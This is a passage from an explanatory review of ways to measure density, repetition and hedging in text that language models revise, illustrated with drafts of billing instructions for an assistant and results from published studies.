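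A high count can also come from bad splitting. Some methods produced a series of units that each repeated the previous one and added a detail. A method based on grammatical analysis turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim that rights are civil, and the original sentences supported only 86% of its units. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding unsupported units. It also makes sense to use the same splitter for every draft in a series and to report its name with the result.

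*OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole calculation for articles written by models. GPT-4o split each article into units and removed duplicates. The researchers then divided the number of remaining units by the article's length and called the result knowledge density.

Other measures with similar names can behave differently. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (2025) defines claim density as the number of unique claims divided by the total number of claims, so it measures repetition and ignores wordiness. Drafts 0 and 1 would both score 1, and draft 2 would score 6/7, or 0.86. *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection* (2025) defines knowledge density as the number of knowledge elements per token, including repeated ones, so repetition could raise a text's score.

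### Idea density

Psychologists were measuring density long before language models could split a text into ideas. Idea density, also called propositional density, is the number of ideas in a text divided by the number of words. Trained coders originally counted the ideas by hand. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* gives the example "The old man walked slowly down the dusty road", which contains five ideas: the man is old, he walked, the walking was slow, the road is dusty, and he walked down it. The sentence has nine words, so its idea density is 5/9, or 0.56.

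Four of those ideas correspond to an adjective, an adverb or a verb, and the fifth to the preposition "down". A computer can therefore estimate the number of ideas by counting certain parts of speech. According to *Idea density in Japanese for the early detection of dementia*, a program called CPIDR counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions in an English text, then applies 37 rules to correct the total.

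idea density ≈ (verbs + adjectives + adverbs + prepositions + coordinating conjunctions, after corrections) / words

Counting ideas by part of speech takes little compute and is repeatable, but a word's part of speech doesn't show whether the idea is useful. In "Be careful to be accurate", four of the five words are verbs or adjectives, for an uncorrected density of 0.80. Counting each "be" and its adjective as one idea lowers the density to 0.40. "Answer billing questions from the account record" has one verb and one preposition in seven words, for a density of 0.29. By either count, the empty first sentence is denser than the second, which specifies where the assistant should look.

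*A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* provides some evidence that the problem is general. The study compared CPIDR's scores for 30 people's speech with a separate measure of how much meaning their sentences contained, and found almost no relationship (r = 0.053). This was a small sample of speech from an unusual group, so it can't show how CPIDR behaves on edited drafts. Scores also differ between storytelling and exposition, according to *Propositional density*, a review of the research, so replacing an explanation with an anecdote might change a draft's score simply because the genre changed.

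### Surprisal

The third family of measures uses a language model's predictions. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log<sub>2</sub> p(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The sum of the surprisals is the information content of the whole text, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean surprisal, which is a kind of density.

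In this sense, "information" means unpredictability. Suppose an instruction begins "pass the customer to a". The ending "person" would be fairly predictable. "Supervisor" might have a higher surprisal and would make the instruction more specific. "Trombone" would have a far higher surprisal but would be useless. Typing errors, invented figures and sudden changes of subject can also raise the mean surprisal.

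Low surprisal is also an ambiguous sign of bloat. Stock phrases and repeated passages are easy to predict, but a necessary instruction can be too. The score also depends on the model, because a fact has lower surprisal under a model that has already learned it. Two drafts can be compared only if the same model computed both scores, with the same preceding text.

Some researchers measure how evenly surprisal is spread across a text. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023) gives one formula, which averages the change in surprisal from each word to the next. The hypothesis is that large swings make a text harder to process, so two drafts with the same mean surprisal could differ in how easy they are to read.

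### What editors object to in "slop"

These formulas don't show whether readers notice or mind low density. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question from the reader's perspective. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality text that appears to come from a language model, and low density is one of several complaints behind the term.

They began by asking 19 people to define slop and list its characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing and five in writing, and the others were in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Shaib and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and merged those that overlapped. Relevance came up in nine people's answers, factual errors and repetition in seven each, and density in five. The final list had seven categories:

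- density: many words that convey little
- relevance: material that doesn't serve the question or purpose
- factuality: false or misleading statements
- bias: a missing or inappropriate point of view
- structure: repetition and formulaic patterns
- coherence: poor organisation
- tone: unnatural, wordy or needlessly complicated language, or the wrong voice

Five professional copy editors tried out the categories on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, then met to discuss how to apply them. Three of the five did the main annotation. Each reviewed 71 articles and 41 answers, and all three saw the same 45 articles and 10 answers. The articles included versions written by people, versions written by models, and model-written versions meant to hide the usual signs of model writing. For each text, an editor first judged whether it was slop overall, then marked and categorised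 problem passages.

#### Agreement between the editors

The editors often marked the same passages in the articles, with 64% to 80% of one editor's passages overlapping with another's. They agreed much less on whether a whole text was slop. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. On Gwet's AC<sub>1</sub>, a similar statistic that is less affected when one answer is rare, they scored 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16.

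Density seemed to do better, with an AC<sub>1</sub> of 0.55 for the three editors together, but agreement varied widely between pairs. Two editors scored 0.94, but the density label had a prevalence of only 7.3% for that pair, so most of their agreement was about texts that neither had given the label. Each of them scored 0.30 or lower with the third editor, who used the label far more often. Even experienced copy editors, after several rounds of discussion, had different thresholds for how much filler was too much.

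#### What predicted the judgement

All seven categories helped predict whether an editor called a text slop. Relevance had the largest coefficient (0.06), followed by density and tone (0.05 each). The number of marked passages also correlated with the overall judgement (0.63).

The significant predictors depended on the type of text. In news articles, which averaged 871 words, they were density, relevance, tone, coherence and bias. In the answers, which averaged 55 words and so had little room for padding, they were factual errors and structure.

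These results are partly circular. The same editors made the overall judgement and marked the passages, and the written guide told them to mark passages if they had judged the text to be slop. They also marked some texts they hadn't judged to be slop, but the instruction would still have strengthened the link between the marks and the judgement. The study also didn't test whether anyone learned less from the texts the editors disliked. It provides evidence that low density annoys professional readers, which is only indirect evidence that it makes a text less useful.

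#### How well automatic measures did

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the editors' overall judgement automatically. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen slop text above a randomly chosen text that isn't slop. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best classifiers used only features of sentence structure and scored 0.64 or 0.68, depending on the statistical method. Classifiers that used a set of existing automatic measures, including measures of density, did worse.

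Language models did poorly as judges. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were given the editors' guide and labelled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third. Agreement between the models and the editors, measured by kappa, was close to zero.

GPT-5 had the opposite problem, marking too much, when it looked for one kind of fault at a time. Asked about density, it found low-density passages in every news article tested, while the editors had marked them in 32%. Only about a quarter of the text it marked overlapped with theirs. Newer models may do better, but a critic that looks for padding in a critique-and-revise loop could also mark too much.

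#### A measure that seems to point the wrong way

Shaib and colleagues propose idea density and token entropy as automatic measures of information density, with entropy calculated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They take higher mean entropy as a sign of lower information density, but the usual reading is the opposite, that less predictable text carries more information.

Part of the difficulty is that the study lists the measure as surprisal in one place and describes it as entropy in another. Surprisal depends on the token that appeared. Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects on average before it sees the token:

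entropy = −Σ p(token) × log<sub>2</sub> p(token)

Entropy is a sum over every token that could come next. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. The entropy is 0.08 bits, but if the unlikely token appears, its surprisal is 6.6 bits.

The distinction between entropy and surprisal doesn't explain the reversed direction. If a model's predictions are good, mean entropy and mean surprisal should be close over a long text, since entropy is the expected value of surprisal. The editors' guide illustrates low density with a sentence that begins "In today's fast-paced modern world". Language models predict clichés like this well, so they should have low entropy, even if one might argue that vague writing leaves a model unsure what comes next.

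For the entropy measure, the study cites *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021), which found that people judged sentences less acceptable when information was spread unevenly. This finding supports a second claim by Shaib and colleagues, that uneven entropy can be a sign of slop, but it doesn't support reading high average entropy as low density.

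The reversal probably had no effect on the classifiers, which learned from the data whether each measure should count for or against a text. It would matter to anyone who compared drafts by the raw number, because the two readings would rank them in opposite orders. It is safest to report mean surprisal as a measure of predictability and leave open whether the unpredictable parts are content or noise.

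### Making summaries denser without making them longer

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) tested density more directly by holding length almost constant. Using their Chain of Density prompt, GPT-4 first wrote a deliberately vague and wordy summary of a news article. It then identified one to three important missing entities, such as people, places or organisations, and rewrote the summary to include them in the same number of words. It repeated this until it had five summaries.

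Adams and colleagues had a model repeatedly criticise and revise its summaries of 100 articles. The criticism was always that something was missing, and because the length was fixed, the model had to compress old material to make room. They measured density as the number of distinct entities per token. Four of the researchers then read each article with its five summaries in random order and chose the best.

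| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Entities per token | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 | not in the vote |
| Human-written | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 | not in the vote |

The first and last summaries had the same average length, a growth factor of 1, but the last was nearly twice as dense. The second summary got the most votes, and the median vote was for the third. Adams and colleagues infer from the median that readers prefer a density of about 0.15, which matches the human-written summaries.

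The evidence for that figure is weak. The most popular summary had a density of 0.129, only slightly above the 0.122 that GPT-4 produced with an ordinary prompt. Nobody directly compared the ordinary or human-written summaries with the other five. The first of those five lost badly, but the prompt had told GPT-4 to pad it with filler. The judges were four of the paper's authors, who agreed little better than chance on individual articles, with a kappa of 0.112.

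The fall in votes after the second summary is still useful evidence, because length can't explain it. GPT-4's own ratings suggest that falling coherence is a reason. Coherence fell at every step, from 4.96 out of 5 to 4.61, while informativeness rose from 4.34 for the first summary to 4.74 for the fourth.

Whether an extra entity helped depended on what it was and what was cut or shortened to fit it in. In a football story, the judges preferred a denser version that named the opposing team and its goalscorers. In a story about a cyberattack on a French television network, they preferred the less dense version. The denser one added details about the network's audience and partners, and squeezed the attack and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase.

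Counting entities also suits news better than other kinds of text. No draft of the billing instructions contains the name of a person, place or organisation, so their entity density stays at zero.

### Why usefulness can fall at either end

A text with too little information per word wastes its reader's time, while one with too much can lack the explanations and connections needed to follow it. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) suggested a version of this idea based on surprisal, in which good text has an information content close to the average for text of its kind.

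Meister and colleagues tested this by having two older models write stories and news summaries, using several methods of choosing each word, and asking people to rate the results. Texts within one standard deviation of the expected information content got significantly higher ratings than those outside it. The worst-rated stories tended to have far less information than expected. The clearest evidence therefore concerns text that is too predictable. For text that is too surprising, they rely more on earlier findings that unpredictable words take more effort to read.

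Later work on summaries gives some support to the worry that text can be too dense. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared researchers' and language models' very short summaries of scientific papers. The models' summaries scored as harder to read than the original abstracts on seven standard readability formulas, while the researchers' scored as slightly easier. The study links easier reading to a lower density of named entities. These formulas don't test comprehension, so a poor score suggests, but doesn't show, that readers will struggle.

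A denser article can be less relevant, because it may be full of distinct facts that its reader didn't ask for. In OmniThink, Xi and colleagues compared several systems for researching and writing articles, and a separate model scored the results out of 5. When DeepSeek-R1 did the writing, articles from a system called STORM had a knowledge density of 11.57 and a relevance score of 2.42, while those from another system, oRAG, had a lower density of 10.44 but scored 4.56 for relevance.

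The best density also depends on what the reader already knows, since an explanation that a beginner needs is padding to an expert. The billing instructions can be compressed to eight words: "Billing: account record. No answer: say so, transfer." This arguably keeps all three units of information and so triples the density to 37.5 units per 100 words. But "no answer" could now mean that the customer has stopped replying, and on a billing line "transfer" could refer to a payment.

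## How is repetition detected, and do later rounds add anything new?

The last sentence of draft 2, "Where appropriate, rely on the account record when answering billing questions", repeats a rule from draft 0. When repeats are counted by meaning, the draft's redundancy is 14% by units (one of seven) or 19% by words (11 of 59).

Counting repetition separately for each round shows when it was added, which figures for the whole draft don't. None of the 14 words added in round 1 restate anything, but 11 of the 21 words added in round 2 (52%) do. A reader can spot the repeats in a text of 59 words, but in a long report software has to find them, either by matching wording or by comparing meanings.

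### Phrases that no earlier draft contained

Lexical novelty, which Javaji and colleagues measured in their models' research ideas, is the share of two- and three-word phrases that are new. It detects copied wording but not paraphrase. The last sentence of draft 2 is a paraphrase, but seven of its ten two-word phrases are new, as are eight of its nine three-word phrases, for a novelty of 15/19, or 0.79. The other three two-word phrases ("the account", "account record" and "billing questions") come from draft 0. The sentence before it, which adds a new rule, scores 16/17, or 0.94, so both sentences count as mostly novel.

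The score also falls when a revision keeps the old text and adds to it, because the old phrases stay in the total. If we count only two-word phrases within sentences, 12 of the 34 phrases in draft 1 are new (0.35), compared with 15 of the 53 in draft 2 (0.28). Round 2 therefore scored lower even though it introduced more new phrases. Scoring only the inserted text avoids this.

To measure repetition within a single draft, researchers often divide the number of different phrases by the total number of phrases. This score falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed that longer artificial texts scored much lower than shorter ones, even though all their words came from the same distribution. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) corrects for length by ranking each text against others with the same word count. That ranking used 800,000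 stories, so ranking instructions would require a separate comparison set of instructions.

### Compression

Gzip, a common program for shrinking files, replaces a string of characters that has already occurred with a short reference to the earlier occurrence. Repetitive text therefore shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines the measure this way:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

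A higher ratio means more repetition. Other papers, including *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), use the inverse, so any reported ratio needs a definition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, which would be 1.85 and 1.70 under the formula above.

The compression ratio is quick to compute, and in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* it correlated strongly with most phrase-based measures. Like them, it is poor at detecting paraphrased repetition, and it is also distorted by length. Full news articles had a ratio of 2.615, against 2.369 for their first three sentences. When the researchers cut all the texts to equal length, the ratios were 2.268 and 2.274, so the difference came from length.

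Those ratios describe 500 texts joined together, so they also reflect stock phrases that separate articles share. At equal length, the joined summaries from every model were more compressible than the human-written ones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* compressed texts one at a time and found machine text less compressible. This difference in method may explain why the results seem to conflict, since a model can vary its wording within a document and still produce documents that resemble each other.

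Cutting drafts to equal length works badly for a critique-and-revise loop, which may put its additions at the end. The first 24 words of draft 2 are exactly draft 0, so cutting draft 2 to that length would remove everything the loop added. A better method, from *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, is to compress longer and longer opening portions of the same text and plot the compression ratio. A passage that copies earlier wording should appear as a change in the curve.

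### Similarity of embeddings

Comparing the embedding of each new sentence with those of earlier sentences can reveal a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But sentences on the same topic also tend to have similar embeddings, so a new exception to a rule may look like a repeat of the rule.

The cutoff for counting two texts as similar depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The mean cosine similarity was 0.924 with the model DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE, and 0.111 with mpnet. With DeBERTa, a cutoff of 0.9 would therefore classify the average random pair as repetition.

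To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments and cut each one to its first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. As the excerpts got longer, the mean similarity between different comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Javaji and colleagues found that the embedding distance between Llama's drafts fell as the drafts grew 16-fold, so that fall may be partly due to length.

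*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), by contrast, concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift similarity much. It compared 4,410 passages with their paraphrases and found no strong correlation between any single number in the embeddings and relative length. Many weak correlations can add up, though, and mpnet's steadiness suggests that some embedding models are less sensitive to length than others. Liu and Shu's placebo test, applied to a series of drafts, would show how much similarity to expect from length alone. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length and recalculated the result. The placebo reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal users that an earlier study of the same forums had found.

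### Entailment

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to stop repetition from inflating scores for factual accuracy. These scores are usually the share of a text's claims that a source supports, so a biography of Joe Biden that just stated ten times that he is human would get a perfect score. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and CORE counts both claims in a pair only if neither entails the other.

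This rule still leaves a choice about which claims to keep. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so only one of them can count. If all claims had equal weight, the vaguer one might be kept. Jiang and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that are harder to guess from trivial facts, such as the subject being a person.

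In a revised draft, a new unit adds nothing if an old unit entails it. If the new unit entails the old one instead, it is at least as specific, and the old one can probably be deleted. Instructions are neither true nor false, so they must be rewritten as descriptions of behaviour before they can be tested. "The assistant answers billing questions from the account record" entails "The assistant relies on the account record for billing questions where appropriate", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the second version allows exceptions. An entailment test can find this repeat, which the phrase count missed, but it can't detect any harm the weaker copy may do.

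Entailment models are designed for short passages, so the usual approach is to test units in pairs. Testing every pair of n units in both directions takes n(n − 1) comparisons, which is 42 for draft 2 and 9,900 for a text with a hundred units. If the model wrongly found entailment in 1% of comparisons, the longer text would produce about 99 false repeats. Testing pairs also misses units that follow only from two others combined. For example, "Only the accounts team answers billing questions" and "The accounts team stops work at five" together entail "Nobody answers billing questions after five", but neither does alone.

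### Ten rounds of self-critique

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) applied several of these measures to 144 runs of ten rounds each. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all small models since overtaken by newer ones. In half of the runs, the model had only its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. In the other half, in round 3, it also received the result of one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual check.

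Without the check, the normalised edit distance between drafts fell by 55%:

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

The share of new three-word phrases fell almost to zero by rounds 6 and 7. Length stayed stable, so a growth factor would not have detected this. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or dropped slightly. In rounds 6 and 7, Gemini was still making sizeable edits but adding hardly any new phrases, which suggests churn, meaning that it was rearranging, cutting or restoring old wording.

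The instruction not to add information must account for some of the lost novelty, so the experiment doesn't show how a loop behaves without it. The slowdown also varied more between runs than the averages suggest. DeVilling defined a plateau as a three-round average edit distance below 0.05, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked runs reached a plateau.

In the runs with an outside check, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4. Adding the new fact or result from a check requires edits, so edit distance was likely to rise whether or not the answer improved.

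In the experiment by Javaji and colleagues, Llama's mathematics answers improved even though the model received no outside information. DeVilling therefore goes too far in arguing that a loop without outside evidence can only rephrase what the model already believes.

### Information gain per pass

Edit distance and novelty measure change in any direction. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, instead measured whether each revision moved a model towards the correct answer:

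information gain in pass k = log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub> − log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k−1</sub>

Here p is the probability that the model answers correctly, which Tao and colleagues estimated from ten runs. A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.6 is a gain of 0.26 bits, and a fall gives a negative number. As they acknowledge, the gain only restates the change in p, so it isn't separate evidence from accuracy.

The main test had 709 multiple-choice questions. Each gave a mathematics problem and a selected answer, which could be wrong, and asked which of four explanations best matched that answer. On these questions, Tao and colleagues compared three strategies over up to five passes, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 taking turns as the reviser:

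- self-revision, in which a model repeatedly revised its own answer
- self-ensemble revision, in which it saw independent first answers of its own before revising
- cross-model revision, in which it saw the other model's answer

Under all three, any gain came almost entirely in the first revision, and later gains were close to zero. Seeing a stronger model's answer helped for one revision, while seeing a weaker model's answer didn't help.

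A single revision barely changed the models' accuracy on these questions. GPT-4o went from 80.1% correct to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 95.3%. In a separate test of newer models, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average.

The one exception came from a different task, in which models answered in their own words questions about the order of events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 54.8% right when it revised and 53.0% when it answered again without revising (p = 0.002). Tao and colleagues write that no model improved significantly, but their table marks this small gain, in one of fifteen tests, as significant.

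When GPT-4o was told whether its first answer was right, its accuracy rose to 86.5%, compared with 79.1% when it revised without this outside signal. But it corrected only 33.4% of its wrong answers, about as many as it would have by guessing among the other three options.

A writer revising a report has no fixed list of answers to choose from. Tao and colleagues left free-form answers out of the information measure for this reason. Multiple-choice tests can show that another pass doesn't, by itself, give a model information about which answer is right, which matters for the facts in a report. But they don't measure whether revision adds a missing explanation, removes a repeat or puts a definition where the reader needs it.

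### When repetition is useful

Some repetition is deliberate and can help the reader. A summary at the start of a long report should contain nothing that the body doesn't, so an entailment test would mark all of it as redundant, yet it may be the only page that a busy reader finishes. Repeating a definition twenty pages later saves the reader from having to look it up, and a rule may be easier to follow if it is restated beside the step it governs.

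There is direct evidence that repetition can help models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models, giving them each prompt either once or twice in a row. When the models answered without reasoning step by step, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and significantly harmed it in none. On one task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

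The proposed explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so they can use a question that follows the first copy of a list when processing the second copy, but not when processing the first. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Current models often reason before answering, so they may gain little from repetition.

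Repeating only part of a prompt has given weaker results. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models reading tests with the question included one, three or five times and found no significant effect. Paraphrasing the question didn't help either.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) tested a closer match to a restated rule. Models had to judge whether the writer of a social media post was depressed, and the prompt included an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". Repeating that instruction at the end of the prompt improved some Mistral models by more than 10% and most others by 1% to 2%, but made Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo worse. Some of the benefit may have come from replies that were easier to score.

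None of these experiments tested a hedged restatement like the one in draft 2, where the second version is weaker than the first. An exact copy is as strong as the original, although a later round may edit only one of them. Phrase counts and compression would penalise an exact copy more than a loose paraphrase, even though the exact copy is less likely to change the rule.

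## How are caveats counted against substantive claims?

An obvious measure is the number of qualifications divided by the number of substantive claims or instructions. This ratio ends up high if a loop keeps adding qualifications like those in the billing instructions, where draft 1 warns that records "may sometimes be out of date" and draft 2 puts "Where appropriate" in front of a rule that needed no qualification. Qualifications and claims are both hard to count, and a high ratio can come from an honest text as well as an evasive one.

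### Hedges, caveats, conditions and disclaimers

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A caveat is a whole statement that limits or warns about another claim without making a main point of its own. A condition specifies when an instruction applies, and a disclaimer describes the speaker's limits.

| Kind | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The payment has probably arrived" | Lowers confidence in one claim |
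| Caveat | "Note that records may sometimes be out of date" | Warns about everything the record shows |
| Condition | "If the record does not show the answer, say so" | Changes what the assistant does |
| Disclaimer | "I am an automated assistant and cannot give tax advice" | Limits what the speaker answers for |

Counting words from a list doesn't reliably separate caveats, hedges and conditions. The caveat in the table contains two hedges, "may" and "sometimes", so a program that counts hedging words counts two where a reader counts one caveat. "Where appropriate" has the form of a condition, but it works as a hedge because it doesn't specify when relying on the record is appropriate. The condition in draft 0 isn't a caveat, because without it the assistant would pass every customer to a person.

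### Finding hedges by cue and scope

Most hedge detection starts from cues, the words or phrases that signal uncertainty. For *The BioScope corpus* (2008), Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues had two linguists independently annotate more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. They marked the shortest cue that expressed the uncertainty and its scope, the longest stretch of the sentence that the cue could affect. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of" and the scope runs from there to "cystitis", so the thickening falls outside the scope and is stated as fact.

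A word can be a hedge in one sentence and not in another. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work" but not in a sentence about larvae that appear two days late. In the radiology reports, "or" was a hedge in 98.08% of its uses, typically because the doctor was choosing between two diagnoses, compared with only 8.85% in the abstracts.

Agreement between the two linguists was good but far from perfect. Vincze and colleagues measured it with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of marked items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that were found):

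F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agreement between the two linguists was measured by treating one's marks as correct and scoring the other's against them. For hedge cues, the words that signal uncertainty, agreement was 84.0 out of 100 on the radiology reports and 77.6 on the full papers. For the exact scope, the stretch of text each cue applies to, it was 81.9 on the reports and 62.5 on the papers.

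*Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compares BioScope, which marks words and their scope, with the Genia Event corpus, which marks biological events as uncertain. Caveat counts from the two schemes are therefore not interchangeable.

A competition in 2010 tested how well programs could do the same job. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, report results from 23 teams, most of which trained classifiers on annotated sentences. The best results were:

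| Task | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find uncertain sentences in biology papers | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| Find uncertain sentences in Wikipedia | 72.0 | 51.7 | 60.2 |
| Find each cue and its exact scope in biology papers | 59.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 |

The Wikipedia task was to find sentences containing weasel words, which sound important but are vague, as in "some people claim". These vary more than the hedges in biology papers, and the best system found only about half of the affected sentences. In the scope task, one misplaced boundary made the whole answer wrong.

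These systems predate large language models, and newer classifiers may do better, but they would still need to be checked again on each new subject. For example, the competition's list of typical cues includes "should", which in instructions is usually part of a command rather than a caveat. In a critique-and-revise loop, a fixed program will at least treat unchanged sentences the same way each time, so a person can concentrate on checking those that changed.

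Hedges also differ in strength, but "almost certainly" and "might conceivably" each add one to a simple count. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several language models to estimate how much confidence each hedging expression conveys. These estimates could weight the count, although human readers may interpret the expressions differently than the models do.

### The ratio and its denominator

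For a set of instructions, the ratio can be defined as:

caveat ratio = (caveats + hedging phrases outside caveats) / usable instructions

A usable instruction, as in the density count, specifies what to do in an identifiable case. In a report or essay, the denominator would be the main claims and the reasons for them. The table shows the billing instructions with three possible denominators:

| Draft | Caveats and hedging phrases | Per usable instruction | Per distinct unit | Per 100 words |
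|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 0/3 = 0 | 0 |
| Draft 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Draft 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3.4 |
| Better draft 1 | 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 0 |

Between drafts 1 and 2, the measure rises by 50%, 67% or 29%, depending on the denominator. Counting every distinct unit makes draft 1 look less hedged because the denominator then includes "Be careful to be accurate". The count of usable instructions still includes the harmful rule about always giving the customer an answer, which improves draft 2's ratio from 2/3 to 2/4.

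A simple count of hedging words could even move in the wrong direction. If the list contains "may" and "sometimes" but not "where appropriate", the count falls from 5.3 per 100 words in draft 1 to 3.4 in draft 2, even though draft 2 weakened the rule about using the record.

Counting conditions as caveats is a more serious error. The better version of round 1 has two "if" clauses, one for missing answers and one for stale records. Counting them would give it a ratio of 2/4, the same as draft 2, and penalise it for telling the assistant when to act.

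### When the denominator shrinks

The ratio can also rise without any new caveats. Deleting draft 0's second sentence from draft 1 would leave one usable instruction and one caveat, raising the ratio from 1/3 to 1/1.

Rewriting by models can change the denominator a great deal. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked several models to improve student essays and very short arguments, in a single rewrite and not a loop. The models shortened the essays by between 5% and 37% on average, depending on the collection, but lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%. A classifier then labelled each sentence as a major claim, a claim, a premise (a reason that supports a claim) or none of these. The average changes in claims and premises were:

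| Texts | Claims | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays, first version | +0.06 | −4.88 |
| The same essays, second version | −0.16 | −6.55 |
| The same essays, third version | −0.14 | −8.90 |
| A separate collection of student essays | −0.42 | −2.54 |
| Very short arguments | +1.13 | −0.11 |

Huber and Niklaus did not count caveats, but a hypothetical example shows how these changes would affect the ratio. Suppose the third version of an essay has 3 caveats and 20 claims and premises, a ratio of 0.15. If the rewrite makes the average changes but keeps all 3 caveats, about 11 claims and premises remain, and the ratio rises to 0.27.

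However, the essay may not have lost any reasons. The classifier labels whole sentences, so if a model joins two premises into one sentence, the count falls by one. Huber and Niklaus suspect that this explains much of the drop. In the third-version essays, one of the models, Llama 3.1, merged sentences 7.78 times per text on average and deleted a sentence only 0.74 times. The classifier also has a reported accuracy of only 77% on English texts. Two reviewers compared a sample of originals and rewrites blind, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

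Counting the caveats and claims within each sentence, instead of counting whole sentences, would prevent merged sentences from looking like deletions. Reporting the two counts separately would show which had changed.

### Do hedges build up over revisions?

One experiment has counted hedges in successive drafts of the same text. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand had teams of language models write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using specifications and customer reviews. The same models wrote two reports on each laptop, one in a team whose manager model could send work back for revision up to twice, and one in a team whose manager could only comment.

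In 31 runs, the writer produced a second draft after the manager intervened. Hedges rose from 3.50 to 5.45 per 1,000 words (p < 0.001), and the reports grew by 38 words on average. In the median second draft, 88% of the words came from the first draft in the same order. These teams' first drafts contained about as many hedges as the other teams' reports, so the difference arose during revision.

The 56% increase amounts to only about two extra hedging words in a 1,000-word report. Three runs reached a third draft, which is too few to show whether hedges continue to build up.

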